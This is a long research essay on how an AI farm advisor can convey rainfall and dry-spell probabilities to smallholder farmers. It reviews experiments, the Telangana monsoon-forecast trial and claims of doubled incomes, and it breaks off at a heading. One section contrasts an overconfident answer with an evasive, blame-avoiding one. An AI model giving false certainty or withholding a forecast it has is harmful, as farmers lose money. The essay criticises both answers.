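A 30% chance of a dry spell and a 70% chance of continued rain are the same forecast, but people respond to them differently. Mentioning an outcome draws attention to it. Several studies in the American review also found that people judge a forecast with a higher number to be more accurate, so a "70% chance of sun" seems more accurate than a "30% chance of rain".

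It isn't clear whether describing the good outcome or the bad one makes people more careful. Ripberger and colleagues say that describing the bad outcome can make people avoid risk, but they also report a study in which describing the good outcome led nearly two-thirds of emergency managers to choose the safer option. They rate the research on this question as weak. Craig and colleagues found no agreement among the health reviews about how to frame a risk.

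An advisor can avoid choosing between a positive and a negative framing by giving the chance of both outcomes. Mylne cites an experiment by Joslyn and colleagues in which adding the chance of no rain to a rain forecast significantly reduced the number of people who thought the percentage referred to time or area. Giving both chances also suits a sowing decision because sowing too early and waiting too long both cost money. "Good news, there's a 70% chance the rains will continue" is a much stronger encouragement to sow than "Out of 10 seasons like this, expect about 7 in which the rains continue and 3 in which a long dry spell follows."

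People tend to take "can" as referring to the most extreme possible outcome and "will" as referring to likelier ones. "The dry spell can last three weeks" may therefore frighten a farmer more than the forecast justifies.

### Text, picture or voice

If the farmer has a screen, a simple picture can help, and the best-supported type is an icon array, a grid of small symbols coloured to show the chance. For a 30% risk, an advisor could send a row of ten fields, three brown and seven green. Both reviews found that icon arrays improve understanding, and Ripberger and colleagues add that pictures are especially useful for people who struggle with numbers. When the aim is to inform rather than persuade, the picture should show all ten fields, not just the three brown ones, because one of the health reviews that Craig and colleagues summarize found that graphs emphasizing only the people affected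 were more likely to change behaviour.

The reviews disagree about bar charts. Craig and colleagues list them among the formats that improve understanding, while Ripberger and colleagues advise against them. They may be discussing different charts, since some of the studies behind the advice against them concern bars that show an average with an error range, which are harder to read than bars whose height is simply the percentage. An AI advisor can avoid the issue by using an icon array.

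Maps and plotted ranges are riskier. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020) explain in *Uncertainty Visualization* that people tend to treat places just outside a danger zone outlined on a map as safe. Both experts and beginners misread plotted intervals, even after extensive instruction. Any graphic should come with a sentence stating the uncertainty, since Joslyn and Savelli found that people may not notice that a graphic is about uncertainty.

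Many farmers will hear the answer rather than read it. Ripberger and colleagues sort their evidence into words, numbers and pictures, with no category for speech, so most advice on spoken probabilities has to come from common sense. A listener can't look back at the number, and "thirty" may sound like "thirteen" over the phone. NOAA's *Tailoring Probabilistic Information to Community Needs*, guidance for American forecasters, warns that too many probabilities can overwhelm people, so one event and one number per message is a sensible limit.

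A spoken answer might be: "This is the forecast for your block. Think of 10 seasons that start like this one. In about 3 of them, there is a long dry spell soon after sowing, with no useful rain for ten days or more. In about 7, the rain continues." The advisor can then offer to repeat the forecast or send the numbers by text message.

### Farmers with little schooling

Forecasters often object that ordinary people don't understand probabilities, and the objection seems stronger for farmers who left school early. The best direct test comes from the non-profit Precision Development (PxD), which runs a phone advisory service for Indian coffee growers with the government's Coffee Board. According to PxD's *Precision Forecasting*, the service reaches more than 130,000 farmers in four states. In 2024, PxD added five-day rainfall forecasts in Karnataka, first for 1,200 farmers and later for 50,000.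 It randomly assigned users to different kinds of message.

Some farmers heard a flat prediction, such as "1.3 inches of rain is expected". Others heard probabilities, such as a 60% chance of at least an inch of rain, with a median of 1.3 inches. Farmers who heard the probabilities trusted the service's accuracy more and were more likely to make it their main source of forecasts. Their own expectations of the weather also became more precise and closer to the forecast. This is encouraging in a state where fewer than half of surveyed farmers had trusted the rainfall forecasts available to them, according to PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making*.

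The result counts against the idea that farmers will simply be confused, but PxD's summary doesn't give the size of the effects or separate farmers by schooling. Besides the percentage, the probabilistic message also adds a one-inch threshold and a second sentence. On a phone call, "Half the time you'd get more than 1.3 inches, and half the time less" would be clearer than "median."

Farmers' trust and expectations are also easier to improve than their decisions. Before the service began, PxD designed games to test whether coffee farmers could choose the action with the higher expected payoff, according to the trial's registration, *Probabilistic Weather Forecasts and Agricultural Decision Making in Rural India*. One group first watched a PxD video explaining probability. An operator could try a similar lesson in a minute of audio.

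Evidence from household surveys also weakens the objection. Economists often ask people in poor countries how likely they think various events are, sometimes by having them divide ten beans or stones among the possible outcomes. *Measuring subjective expectations in developing countries* (Delavande, Giné and McKenzie, 2011) reviewed this work and found that people could generally understand and answer the questions, and that their answers helped predict what they later did. Expressing a belief with stones differs from understanding a forecast over the phone, but it requires much the same idea of chance.

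Schooling and skill with numbers still matter. Ripberger and colleagues found that people who are less comfortable with numbers pay more attention to the story around a risk, such as what happened in similar cases, while others concentrate on the probability. An advisor can serve both groups by giving the probability along with a past year that farmers in the district will remember: "The chance is about 3 in 10. It happened in 2023, when many people here had to sow again." The advisor should choose a year that matches the event and always include the number, so that farmers don't judge the risk from one vivid year alone.

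Poor translation may be a bigger obstacle than probability. In 101Reporters' *Mission Mausam faces rural roadblock*, farmers in Madhya Pradesh describe government weather pages that are only in English, or in Hindi so technical that they can't follow the terms for humidity and cloud cover. The Hindi word that forecasters use for chance, *sambhavna*, can mean possibility or probability, so without a number it may be as vague as "possible" in English. The IPCC study covered 17 languages, but its participants read statements about the climate. A sentence that works in English could fail in spoken Telugu or Swahili for reasons that an experiment in English wouldn't reveal.

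The people in most of these experiments are also very different from the farmers who will hear the messages. LeClerc's students had an average age of 19.5. Most of the 89 studies that Kause and colleagues reviewed took place in Europe or the United States, and only seven used nationally representative samples. Before sending a new wording to a million phones, an operator should read the message aloud to a few dozen farmers in each language and ask them to explain in their own words what might happen, where and when.

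## Whether to give the odds, a recommendation or both

A farmer who understands that there is a 22% chance of a dry spell may still ask whether to sow. The advisor could give only the odds and leave the decision to the farmer, answer only yes or no, or recommend an action and give the odds behind it. The evidence favors the third option, as long as the advisor bases its recommendation on what it knows about the farm.

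### The case for odds

Aitken and colleagues had to choose a message for millions of farmers without knowing anything about their land, savings or debts. They started from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. He proved that when one message is made by removing detail from another, people who get the detailed message can expect to do at least as well as people who get the reduced one, whatever decision they face. For example, a forecaster can use a cutoff to turn a 22% chance of a dry spell into "no dry spell expected", but a farmer who hears only that can't recover the 22%.

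Proposition 1 in their paper applies this to farming, showing that if a forecast is calibrated, every farmer can expect to do at least as well with the probabilities as with a yes-or-no forecast made from them. This is because a farmer who has the probability can always make the same choice they would have made with the yes-or-no forecast, and can sometimes make a better one.

In the planting example, the threshold is about 17% for the farmer with no other income and about 27% for the neighbour with $1,000 from elsewhere. If the risk is 22% and the advisor tells both to sow, the first farmer loses the equivalent of a guaranteed $29 a hectare. If it tells both to wait, the neighbour loses the equivalent of $21.

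Some farmers replace their own estimate with the forecast because they assume the forecaster has already taken into account everything they know. Aitken and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that if this assumption is true, a calibrated forecast leaves none of these farmers worse off on average. These farmers gain only if the forecast also contains something they didn't know.

Calibration alone doesn't protect farmers from bad decisions. Suppose that in a district where early and late first rains are equally common, a dry spell follows 45% of the early ones and 5% of the late ones. An advisor that ignores the date and gives a 25% chance of a dry spell every year is perfectly calibrated. But a risk-neutral farmer who trusts that figure, and whose threshold for waiting is 30%, will sow every year. After an early rain, sowing is worth $320 a hectare on average and waiting is worth $380. A farmer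 who already knew that dry spells often follow early rains would have done better without the advisor.

An advisor should tell the farmer what its figure includes, for example "This already takes into account that your first rain came early." A farmer who doesn't know that may count the early rain twice.

Neither proposition settles what an AI advisor should do. Aitken and colleagues assumed that the forecaster could send only forecasts, so they didn't compare odds with advice fitted to one farm. They also assumed that farmers given a probability will make the best choice for themselves, which people often fail to do.

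### The case for a recommendation

Odds help only if the farmer compares them with the right threshold. In LeClerc's road-salting game, the right threshold was 17%. Some of the students who saw percentages said afterwards that they had used a threshold, which averaged about 31%.

Even professionals with staff ask for plainer answers. LeClerc quotes Michael Walsh, a major general in the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told a meeting of atmospheric scientists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information." A farmer calling from the field has less time and nobody to do the arithmetic.

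People who struggle with numbers might need a recommendation most. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, tested this with three versions of the same game, two of them online with members of the general public. In all three, people with better number skills made better use of the probabilities. But seeing the probabilities didn't make any group do substantially worse, so weak number skills are not a good reason to withhold the odds. When Grounds set the other personal characteristics aside, people with better number skills also made better decisions when they got advice or a plain temperature forecast. This may be partly because they are better at working out what to do, and a recommendation could help everyone else with that.

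### Advice alone, odds alone and both

The most direct evidence comes from LeClerc's experiments. One group of students saw the expected temperature and a recommendation from a computer program, such as "Salting is recommended under these circumstances." The program always recommended the choice with the better average result, so a student who always followed its advice would have used the best strategy.

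The recommendation made no significant difference to the students' decisions or their trust in the forecasts. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the program's reasoning to some students, either by showing how it calculated the 17% or by describing how the advice would pay off over many nights. Neither explanation improved average results, but students who got advice made somewhat fewer mistakes when the chance of freezing was close to the threshold.

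A later experiment with 388 students compared advice alone with advice plus a percentage. It used a lower penalty, which raised the correct threshold to 20%. The table shows the average loss per decision compared with the best possible choices. The first column covers students who saw the more accurate forecasts first, and the second covers groups whose advice used the correct threshold.

| What students saw with the temperature | First experiment | Later experiment |
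|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | $140 | $164 |
| Recommendation | $127 | $130 |
| Percentage | $91 | Not tested |
| Recommendation and percentage | Not tested | $71 |

Adding the percentage to the recommendation clearly helped, and it also made students more likely to follow the advice. Compared with students who never saw the recommendation, those who saw it alone made the recommended choice 11% more often, and those who also saw the percentage did so 20% more often. If an operator hides the odds to keep its advice simple, fewer farmers may follow it.

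Whether a recommendation adds anything to a percentage is less certain, because none of these experiments compared giving both with giving a percentage alone. LeClerc hoped that advice would correct the students' habit of ignoring risks just above the threshold. But students in a third experiment who saw both still left the roads unsalted 60% of the time when the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, although the recommendation was to salt. Students who saw only a temperature left them unsalted 55% of the time.

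The program's record may explain why students ignored it. In the first experiments it recommended salting on 42 of the 60 nights with more accurate forecasts, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of them. The advice was still right, but students gave up on it after an average of three nights. People who are given a percentage at least know in advance that most precautions will look wasted.

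Another explanation from LeClerc is that the program applied a fixed tolerance for risk that students didn't share. In the game, that tolerance could be correct for everybody, because all the players faced the same costs. Farmers' costs differ, so they have better reason than the students to distrust a recommendation from someone who knows nothing about their household.

### What changes when the advisor can ask

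A text message to a whole district has to use the same words for everyone, which is why Aitken and colleagues ruled out individual advice. An AI advisor can ask a farmer about income and seed, estimate the farmer's threshold and recommend an action that fits. It can also ask whether lasting rain has begun and choose a forecast that accounts for the answer. That brings the advisor closer to meeting the condition in Proposition 2.

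Blackwell's reasoning also supports giving a recommendation along with the odds. A farmer who gets both has all the information in either message and can ignore the recommendation. Again, the danger is that some people will accept it without question. If the advisor wrongly assumes that the first farmer has $1,000 from a job, it will recommend sowing the whole field, and only a farmer who hears the assumption can correct it. The recommendation should therefore be conditional: "If this crop is all you live on, I'd hold most of the seed back."

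Conversation also makes it easier to give an answer that is both plain and complete. The advisor can start with the recommendation and the odds, then give the reasons to farmers who ask. A text message has to suit both farmers who want one sentence and those who want the figures.

### Why farmers left earlier decision aids unused

Researchers were building computer programs to advise farmers long before language models existed, and most farmers ignored the programs. In the late 1980s, Australian developers thought the main obstacle was that few farms had computers. *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers* (McCown, Hochman and Carberry, 2002) reported that about 75% of Australian grain growers had one by then, and that hundreds of affordable packages were available. Use of the packages had not grown with computer ownership.

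In *Impact of simulation and decision support systems on sustainable agriculture*, Hochman and Lilley describe a project called FARMSCAPE that tried a different approach. Researchers met small groups of farmers and their advisers on the farmers' own land. There they used APSIM, a computer model that simulates how a crop grows in a given soil and climate, to explore questions the farmers raised. Farmers often said the sessions had given them important insights and changed how they managed their crops, and they were still enthusiastic ten years after the project ended.

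But FARMSCAPE took too much of the researchers' time to continue. *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers* (Hochman, van Rees and colleagues, 2009) describes its cheaper successor, Yield Prophet. The researchers developed it with the Birchip Cropping Group, a farmers' organization in Victoria. Yield Prophet began in 2002 as a monthly fax giving the odds of different yields at five typical sites. From the first issue in May, the fax pointed to a very poor season. The season turned out to be the worst that members could remember, but few had trusted the forecast enough to act on it.

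By 2004 Yield Prophet was a website where growers could test choices for their own fields, which Australians call paddocks. Hunt, van Rees and colleagues, in *Yield Prophet*, explain how it worked:

1. The grower enters soil tests, the crop variety, the sowing date, any fertilizer or irrigation, and the rain that has fallen on the paddock.
2. APSIM simulates the crop up to the present day.
3. It then finishes the season 100 times, using the weather from each of the last 100 years at a nearby station.
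4. The grower sees the odds of different yields and can compare up to three plans, such as three sowing dates.

Showing growers how two sowing dates would have turned out in 100 past years gives them both the odds and a way to work out what the odds mean for their decision. They can choose between the dates without calculating a threshold.

Yield Prophet grew from 47 growers in 2004 to 236 in 2005, when subscribers ran 6,813 reports. According to Hochman and Lilley, 1,686 growers and 377 advisers had used it for 4,949 paddocks by 2018, but those growers were still a small share of Australia's grain producers. CSIRO's *Maximising yields and minimising costs for Australian grain growers* (2016) puts the project's net value at about $26.1 million. CSIRO, the national science agency, helped build the service, so it isn't a neutral judge of its value.

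Accuracy depended heavily on having detailed information about the paddock. In 2005, 49% of the simulated yields were within half a tonne per hectare of the actual harvest, compared with 68% for paddocks with properly measured soil. An AI advisor given only a farmer's district will probably have the same problem, and few smallholders can pay for soil tests.

Most growers used Yield Prophet for only a year or two. Hochman and Lilley don't regard this as failure, because FARMSCAPE's farmers had used the simulations to form their own rules and then no longer needed the service. Some growers may instead have found it too much work or not worth the subscription. But Hochman and Lilley's explanation fits a lesson that developers of these tools later agreed on, that a decision aid should "educate farmers' intuition rather than replace it". Another was that users should be able to try out options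 instead of receiving a single best solution. Hochman and colleagues add that managers usually look for a choice that is good enough and keep checking how it is working out.

To test their own options, farmers used to need a visit from a scientist, or a website and a soil laboratory. An AI advisor can let them do a simple version by phone. If a farmer asks, "What if I sow only half?", the advisor can give the result for a good season and for a dry one. The software behind the advisor should calculate those results, because a language model's guess at the figures would mislead the farmer.

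### A full answer for each neighbour

The answers below use the invented planting figures. Each farmer has one hectare and no seed for a second sowing, and has told the advisor about any other income. Next week's forecast will probably differ little from today's, so it isn't worth waiting for. The advisor gives the odds out of 100 seasons because 17% and 22% would both round to 2 in 10, which would hide the reason for the advice.

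For the farmer with no other income:

> I'd sow about a third of your field now and the rest in two weeks. Out of 100 seasons that start like this one, I'd expect a long dry spell to kill the young plants in about 22 and the rain to continue in about 78. That comes from this morning's forecast for your block and takes into account that you've had your first rain. You told me this crop is all your family lives on. In that position I'd hold back once the chance of a dry spell is above about 17 in 100, but you may be willing to take more risk than that. If it turns dry, this plan leaves you with about $290, instead of $100 if you sow everything now. If the rain continues, you'd make about $420 instead of $500. If you can get seed for a second sowing, I'd sow nearly all of the field now. Otherwise, if next Wednesday's forecast puts the chance of a dry spell at 10 in 100 or lower, I'd sow the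 rest then.

For the neighbour with $1,000 a year from a shop:

> I'd sow the whole field now, while the soil is moist. Out of 100 seasons that start like this one, I'd expect a long dry spell to kill the young plants in about 22 and the rain to continue in about 78. Those odds come from this morning's forecast for your block and account for the first rain you've had. Because you have the shop, I'd accept up to about a 27 in 100 chance of losing the young plants. If the shop is doing badly this year, I'd sow only part of the field. Sowing half now and half in two weeks would leave you with $240 instead of $100 after a dry spell, but you'd make about $16 less on average. If you can't sow before next Wednesday, it would be worth asking me again then, because there'll be a new forecast and less of the season left.

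The odds and their source are the same, and only the recommendation differs. On a phone call, the advisor could stop after the second paragraph and offer to text the rest.

Splitting the field is the best choice for the first farmer. It is worth as much as a guaranteed $386, compared with $380 for waiting. The exact share hardly matters, since sowing half would be worth $385. But if preparing the field twice costs more than a few dollars, waiting is better.

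The first answer invites the farmer to disagree because the threshold of 17 in 100 is only a rough figure.

### An overconfident answer and an evasive one

An overconfident advisor might reply, "Yes, sow today. The monsoon has arrived and the rains will continue, so planting now will give you the best yield." An evasive one might say, "Weather is unpredictable. A dry spell is possible, so consider your soil, seed and finances, and consult a local expert before deciding."

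| Words | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Yes, sow today" | Gives both neighbours the same advice, which is wrong for the one with no other income |
| "The monsoon has arrived" | Names no forecast, and may refer to news from a distant state |
| "The rains will continue" | Presents a 78% chance as a certainty |
| "The best yield" | Describes only the good season and leaves out the $100 season |
| "Weather is unpredictable" | Withholds a forecast that the advisor has |
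| "A dry spell is possible" | Would be equally true at 2% and at 90% |
| "Consider your soil, seed and finances" | Doesn't ask about any of them or explain how they would change the decision |
| "Consult a local expert" | Doesn't say whom to ask or what to ask them, while the soil dries |

The overconfident answer will look right in 78 seasons out of 100, so farmers may come to prefer an advisor that gives such answers. The evasive answer can never turn out wrong, which makes it attractive to an operator worried about blame.

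### Who is responsible when the crop fails

The farmer bears the loss, whoever is at fault. Legal liability will depend on the country and the terms of the service, but each party ought to be judged by whether it could have done better with what it knew at the time. If a forecast gives a 22% chance of a dry spell and one occurs, that alone isn't evidence of bad advice.

The forecaster should be responsible for whether the probability was calibrated. The operator of the AI advisor is responsible for fetching the right forecast, asking about the household, and getting the facts about crops and products right. The farmer is responsible for what they told the advisor and for how much risk they chose to take, but only if they were given the odds and understood them. An operator that says only "sow" has chosen the risk for the household and should accept more of the blame if the crop dies.

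Quoting the odds doesn't clear the operator of blame either. If a farmer took "22%" to mean that a fifth of the days would be dry, the operator can't fairly claim that the farmer accepted the risk. To settle such complaints, the operator needs a record of the forecast, the farmer's answers and the exact words of the advice.

Farmers also tend to blame the advisor when it tells them to sow and the crop dies, but if it tells them to wait and the rains continue, they may never notice that they lost $120 a hectare by not sowing. An operator that tried only to avoid complaints would therefore tell everyone to wait. At a 22% risk, that would cost the neighbour with the shop an average of $32 a hectare. When the operator reviews its advice, it should count the losses from needless waiting as well as the dead crops.

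An operator with many users in one district also has to consider that their crops fail together. If 10,000 farmers each sow a hectare on its recommendation and a dry spell follows, together they will be $2.8 million worse off than if they had waited. Few operators could compensate them, but a government that runs such a service could store seed before the season starts for a second sowing. If that raised the result of a failed first sowing from $100 to $200 a hectare, the threshold for the farmer with no other income would rise from about 17% to 30%, and at a 22% risk that farmer could reasonably sow almost the whole field.

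## What farmers did when they were given forecasts

Farmers act on forecasts they have reason to believe, but the same forecast can lead one farmer to plant more and a neighbour to plant less. The best evidence is a randomized trial that Burlig, Jina and colleagues ran in 250 villages in Telangana, southern India, during the 2022 monsoon season (*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, 2025).

### The Telangana trial

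The researchers chose villages with little irrigation in two districts and randomly assigned 100 to get a monsoon forecast, 50 to get insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to get neither. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, these groups included 497, 248 and 495 households, respectively.

The forecast came from Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses climate data from earlier months to predict, about 40 days ahead, when the rains will reach Telangana. Survey staff visited farmers in May and first told them that the forecast had been within a week of the actual start in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. They then told farmers to expect the first monsoon rain between 11 and 19 June, a dry spell from 20 to 29 June, and continuous rain after that. A farmer who heard only the dates for the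 first rain might have sown just before the dry spell.

The season went much as predicted. All 25 of the researchers' rain gauges had recorded rain by 20 June, and rainfall then declined for about two weeks before increasing again after 29 June.

Before giving the forecast, the staff asked each farmer to spread ten beans over the *kartes*, the roughly two-week periods of the local farming calendar, to show when the monsoon might arrive. Some farmers expected it up to four weeks earlier than others. After the researchers accounted for differences between villages, 46% of the variation remained, so an advisor can't tell when a farmer expects the monsoon just by knowing the farmer's village.

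The staff repeated the bean exercise about two weeks later. In villages without the forecast, farmers' average expected date was 0.70 *kartes*, or roughly ten days, from the actual start. In forecast villages, the gap was about seven days, which is 26% smaller.

That is a cautious response to a forecast with such a good record. Within a district, the onset date has a standard deviation of about 10.5 days. If the forecast's errors follow a bell curve, landing within a week 37 times in 50 implies a standard deviation of about 6.2 days. A farmer who knew only the usual spread of dates, and who took the record at face value, would give the forecast a weight of

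10.5² / (10.5² + 6.2²) = 0.74,

and so move about three-quarters of the way towards it. On average the farmers moved about a quarter of the way. Part of the difference comes from those who declined the forecast, fewer than 15% of the group. The rest had some reason for doubt, because the Potsdam method dates from 2016 and most of the 50 "forecasts" were tests on earlier years. An advisor that quotes a track record should say how much of it comes from forecasts issued before the event.

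### One forecast, opposite responses

Farmers' expectations already affected their plans. In the villages that got neither forecast nor insurance, farmers who expected an early monsoon, and so a longer season, invested more. Burlig and colleagues estimate from records across India that a three-week delay in the monsoon lowers rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%.

The 2022 forecast was for an average start. That was disappointing news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The researchers divided farmers into three groups by their original expectations, and compared each group with similar farmers who had no forecast:

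| What the farmer had expected | Land cultivated | Spending on inputs | Share growing a cash crop | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rain | −22% | −9% | +2 points | −$401 |
| Average timing | −3% | −4% | +5 points | −$119 |
| Late rain | +21% | +31% | +17 points | −$65 |

The clearest changes are the 22% cut in land among farmers who had expected early rain and the increases in spending and cash crops among those who had expected late rain. The 21% increase in land is a little less certain (p = 0.06). The other changes in land, spending and cash crops could easily be due to chance.

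If the three groups are equal in size, the average change in land is less than 2%. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast, when many had changed their plans considerably.

In the insurance arm, the policy paid up to about $190 if the monsoon came at least 30 days late. Farmers who had expected early or average rain invested more once they were insured, while those who had expected late rain did not. An advisor that explains crop insurance would therefore also benefit from knowing what kind of season the farmer expects.

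### Profits, food and a flood

None of the three groups made higher farm profits on average. Farmers who had expected early rain earned $401 less than similar farmers without the forecast, against an average profit of $971 in the comparison villages. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.09), but the estimated difference is larger than their cuts in land and spending would suggest.

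Some of these farmers may have overreacted. A monsoon that starts two or three weeks later than they had hoped usually reduces yields by a few percent, which hardly seems to justify planting a fifth less land. But the yield estimates cover whole districts, including irrigated farms that depend less on the monsoon, so the risk in these villages may have been greater. Either way, an advisor that tells farmers the rains will come later than they thought should also tell them how much such a delay usually affects yields.

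Flooding in early July makes the profits harder to interpret. The forecast group was no more likely to be flooded than the comparison group, but the farmers who had expected late rain had spent more and planted more valuable crops, so they had more to lose. When Burlig and colleagues looked only at the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had expected late rain harvested 57% more than similar farmers without the forecast. Their profits were about $500 higher, but the estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero or negative.

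The researchers hadn't planned this analysis before the trial. It may also mislead, because it leaves out farmers who reported a loss, and farmers who plant more are more likely to have one. One season's profit is a poor test of a forecast in any case.

The results for household welfare were more favorable. Across all forecast villages, food consumption per person rose by 7%, or 87 cents over 30 days. An index that combines consumption, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and the food result is no longer significant once the researchers correct for testing several outcomes.

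The index rose most, by 0.14 standard deviations, among the farmers who had expected early rain, even though their farm profits apparently fell. The trial can't establish why. More of them may have run a business outside farming, but the estimated gain in business profits was only $80 and very uncertain. The timing of the survey could also explain the rise. Some farmers may not have sold their crop by November, when the survey took place, so those who had spent less on seed and labor could have had more cash for food even if their harvest was worth less.

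### Claims that incomes doubled

Some public accounts of this research are far more enthusiastic than the paper. Graham and Hoyer (2025) wrote on Google's blog, in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, that the forecasts had led to "an almost doubling" of farmers' annual income. A press summary on the University of Chicago website repeats the claim.

The October 2025 paper doesn't support it. The estimated change in farm profit is negative in all three groups. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, May 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that profit fell by 40% for farmers who had expected early rain and by 6% for those who had expected late rain. Even the most favorable figure, the uncertain $500 among farmers without flood losses, is less than half of the comparison group's average profit.

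Another figure is almost as widely quoted. Telangana Today (2026) reported that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* credits an AI forecasting system in Telangana with helping some farmers to net savings of up to $560. IGC, a research centre on economic growth, gave the same figure in an earlier account of the trial, for the farmers who had expected early rain. The October 2025 paper reports an average gain of $184 across all forecast villages, which is not statistically significant. In that paper, "net savings" means savings minus debts, not losses that farmers avoided. The "AI" label is also doubtful, because the Potsdam method uses statistics to look for tipping points in the climate.

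An operator that wants farmers to trust its probabilities should be equally careful in what it claims about the benefits of its forecasts. A farmer who hears that forecasts double incomes may borrow to plant more than the evidence justifies.

### Text messages to millions

India's agriculture ministry began sending seasonal forecasts by text message in 2024, with help from PxD. According to PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, 8.6 million farmers in five states received a forecast of total rainfall, and 850,000 in Telangana received a forecast of when the monsoon would start. PxD's total of 9.45 million counts the 400,000 farmers who received both forecasts twice, so the number of farmers reached was probably closer to 9 million.

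In focus groups and phone surveys, farmers had asked for precise dates, short messages and information on how accurate past forecasts had been. PxD's *Scaling Insights* (2025) reports that 90% of 339 farmers surveyed afterwards found the forecasts helpful for planting decisions, and 39% used them to decide when to plant. The survey had no comparison group, but the program did randomize whether 30% or 90% of farmers in a sub-district got the onset forecast. PxD planned to interview about 2,500 people in Telangana around harvest time. Those results would be much more informative than the survey's 90% figure, but PxD's registry doesn't include any.

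The 2025 program sent the blended AI forecasts to about 38 million farmers. The government's Press Information Bureau reports that 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation because of the forecasts. The range presumably comes from the phone surveys in PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, which sampled 15,000 farmers in Odisha, 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar.

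These figures show that many farmers remembered the forecast as useful, but not how many would have acted differently without it. Many would have changed their sowing dates anyway when the monsoon stalled, and might later have credited the forecast. In Bihar and Madhya Pradesh, government call centres conducted the interviews, which may have encouraged polite answers about a government service. In Odisha, PxD deliberately drew 70% of its first sample from farmers who had been more likely than average to answer and listen to forecast calls the year before.

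Odisha also provided a better test. The state could not call everyone, so it chose 57 blocks at random to receive recorded voice calls with the forecast from 22 May to 16 June. Farmers in about 60 other blocks got only the text messages. *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) lists the main outcomes as whether farmers received and remembered the forecast, which crops they chose, when they planted and how much crop damage they had.

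Researchers interviewed 1,007 farmers in the blocks with calls and 1,051 in the others. A March 2026 update in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register trials, describes plans for a second survey covering yields, spending and sales. PxD lists the project as completed, but its registry contains no results. The researchers registered the trial in October 2025, after the first interviews, so the registration protects less than usual against choosing outcomes to suit the data.

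When results appear, they will show the effect of adding a voice call to a text message, not the effect of the forecast itself. If the two groups planted at the same time, the text alone might have been enough, or farmers might have ignored both messages.

The Telangana result can't fill that gap, because the forecasts were different. A visitor explained the forecast to the Telangana farmers in person, about 40 days before the rains. The 2025 messages went out two to four weeks ahead, and most of the skill of those forecasts was in the first two weeks. In the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the economist Michael Kremer estimates that such programs probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. A high ratio is plausible because texts are cheap, but neither program has published measured gains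 in income, and Kremer co-founded PxD, which designed the messages.

### Forecasts for the next two days

Farmers also seem to act on short-range forecasts, which affect smaller decisions. Rudder and Viviano (2024), in *Learning from Weather Forecasts and Short-Run Adaptation*, tested automated voice calls with two-day forecasts of rain and temperature among 400,000 cotton growers in Pakistan's Punjab province. They varied the share of farmers receiving the calls across 35 *tehsils*, roughly equivalent to American counties, and surveyed about 400 farmers a week during the 2022 season.

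Compared with farmers who got no forecast calls in areas where few others did, farmers who got calls in areas where a large share did were 37% to 67% more likely to avoid rain when they irrigated or applied fertilizer and pesticide. Their neighbours who got no calls were also 22% to 46% more likely to avoid rain. In low-coverage areas, farmers who got calls were only 3% to 14% more likely to avoid rain, and those estimates are imprecise.

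The researchers think farmers passed the forecasts on to one another, which is plausible because farmers who received the calls were about 30% more likely to share weather information. But with only 35 *tehsils*, chance differences in local weather could also have contributed. In Telangana, Burlig and colleagues found no sign that the forecast had changed the beliefs of neighbours who hadn't received it, perhaps because only a few households in each village were given it.

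Avoiding rain didn't clearly make the Pakistani farmers richer. The estimated increase in yields was small and imprecise, and spending on inputs went up. In the high-coverage areas, the estimated effect on profits was negative, though not statistically significant. One possible reason is that changing the timing of farm work was itself expensive. An advisor that recommends spraying on Thursday instead of Tuesday should therefore ask whether the farmer can get labor and equipment on Thursday.

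Farmers listened to only about 30% of the messages on average. They listened slightly more where the forecasts were more accurate. The rain forecasts were right on 79% of days overall and on 61% in the worst *tehsil*.

### Acting on a forecast with little skill

Acting on forecasts can also hurt farmers when the forecasts are inaccurate. Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry studied how Indian farmers responded to the official forecast of total monsoon rainfall by comparing the same farmers' choices in different years. Burlig and colleagues report that Rosenzweig and Udry found this forecast remarkably inaccurate, and add that it has no correlation with actual rainfall in much of the country. A farmer in one of those areas who plants more after a favorable forecast takes a larger risk without a better chance of good rain.

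Rosenzweig and Udry also concluded that accurate long-range forecasts could bring very large gains. Rudder and Viviano report that Rosenzweig and Udry found that farmers learn over time how accurate the forecasts are and invest accordingly. With one forecast a year, that learning must be slow. An advisor can spare farmers this process by withholding a national forecast where it has never been accurate. The 2024 program did something similar when it sent rainfall forecasts only to districts where past forecasts had matched local rainfall well.

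Explaining a forecast in person may also help people use it. Anthony Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata studied subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe in *Effects of Seasonal Climate Forecasts and Participatory Workshops* (2005). Farmers who had attended a short workshop, where they could discuss the seasonal forecast and ask questions, were more likely to use it than those who had heard it in other ways. Over the study's two years, farmers who said they had changed their methods because of the forecast also had better harvests relative to their usual ones. But these farmers chose whether to use the forecast, so they may have been more capable or better equipped than the others.

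An AI advisor could offer something like the workshop's question-and-answer session by phone, but none of these studies tested a conversation with a machine. The Farmer.Chat trial under way in Kenya comes closest to a direct test. Telangana has begun sending AI monsoon forecasts over WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*.

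### Asking first, and early enough

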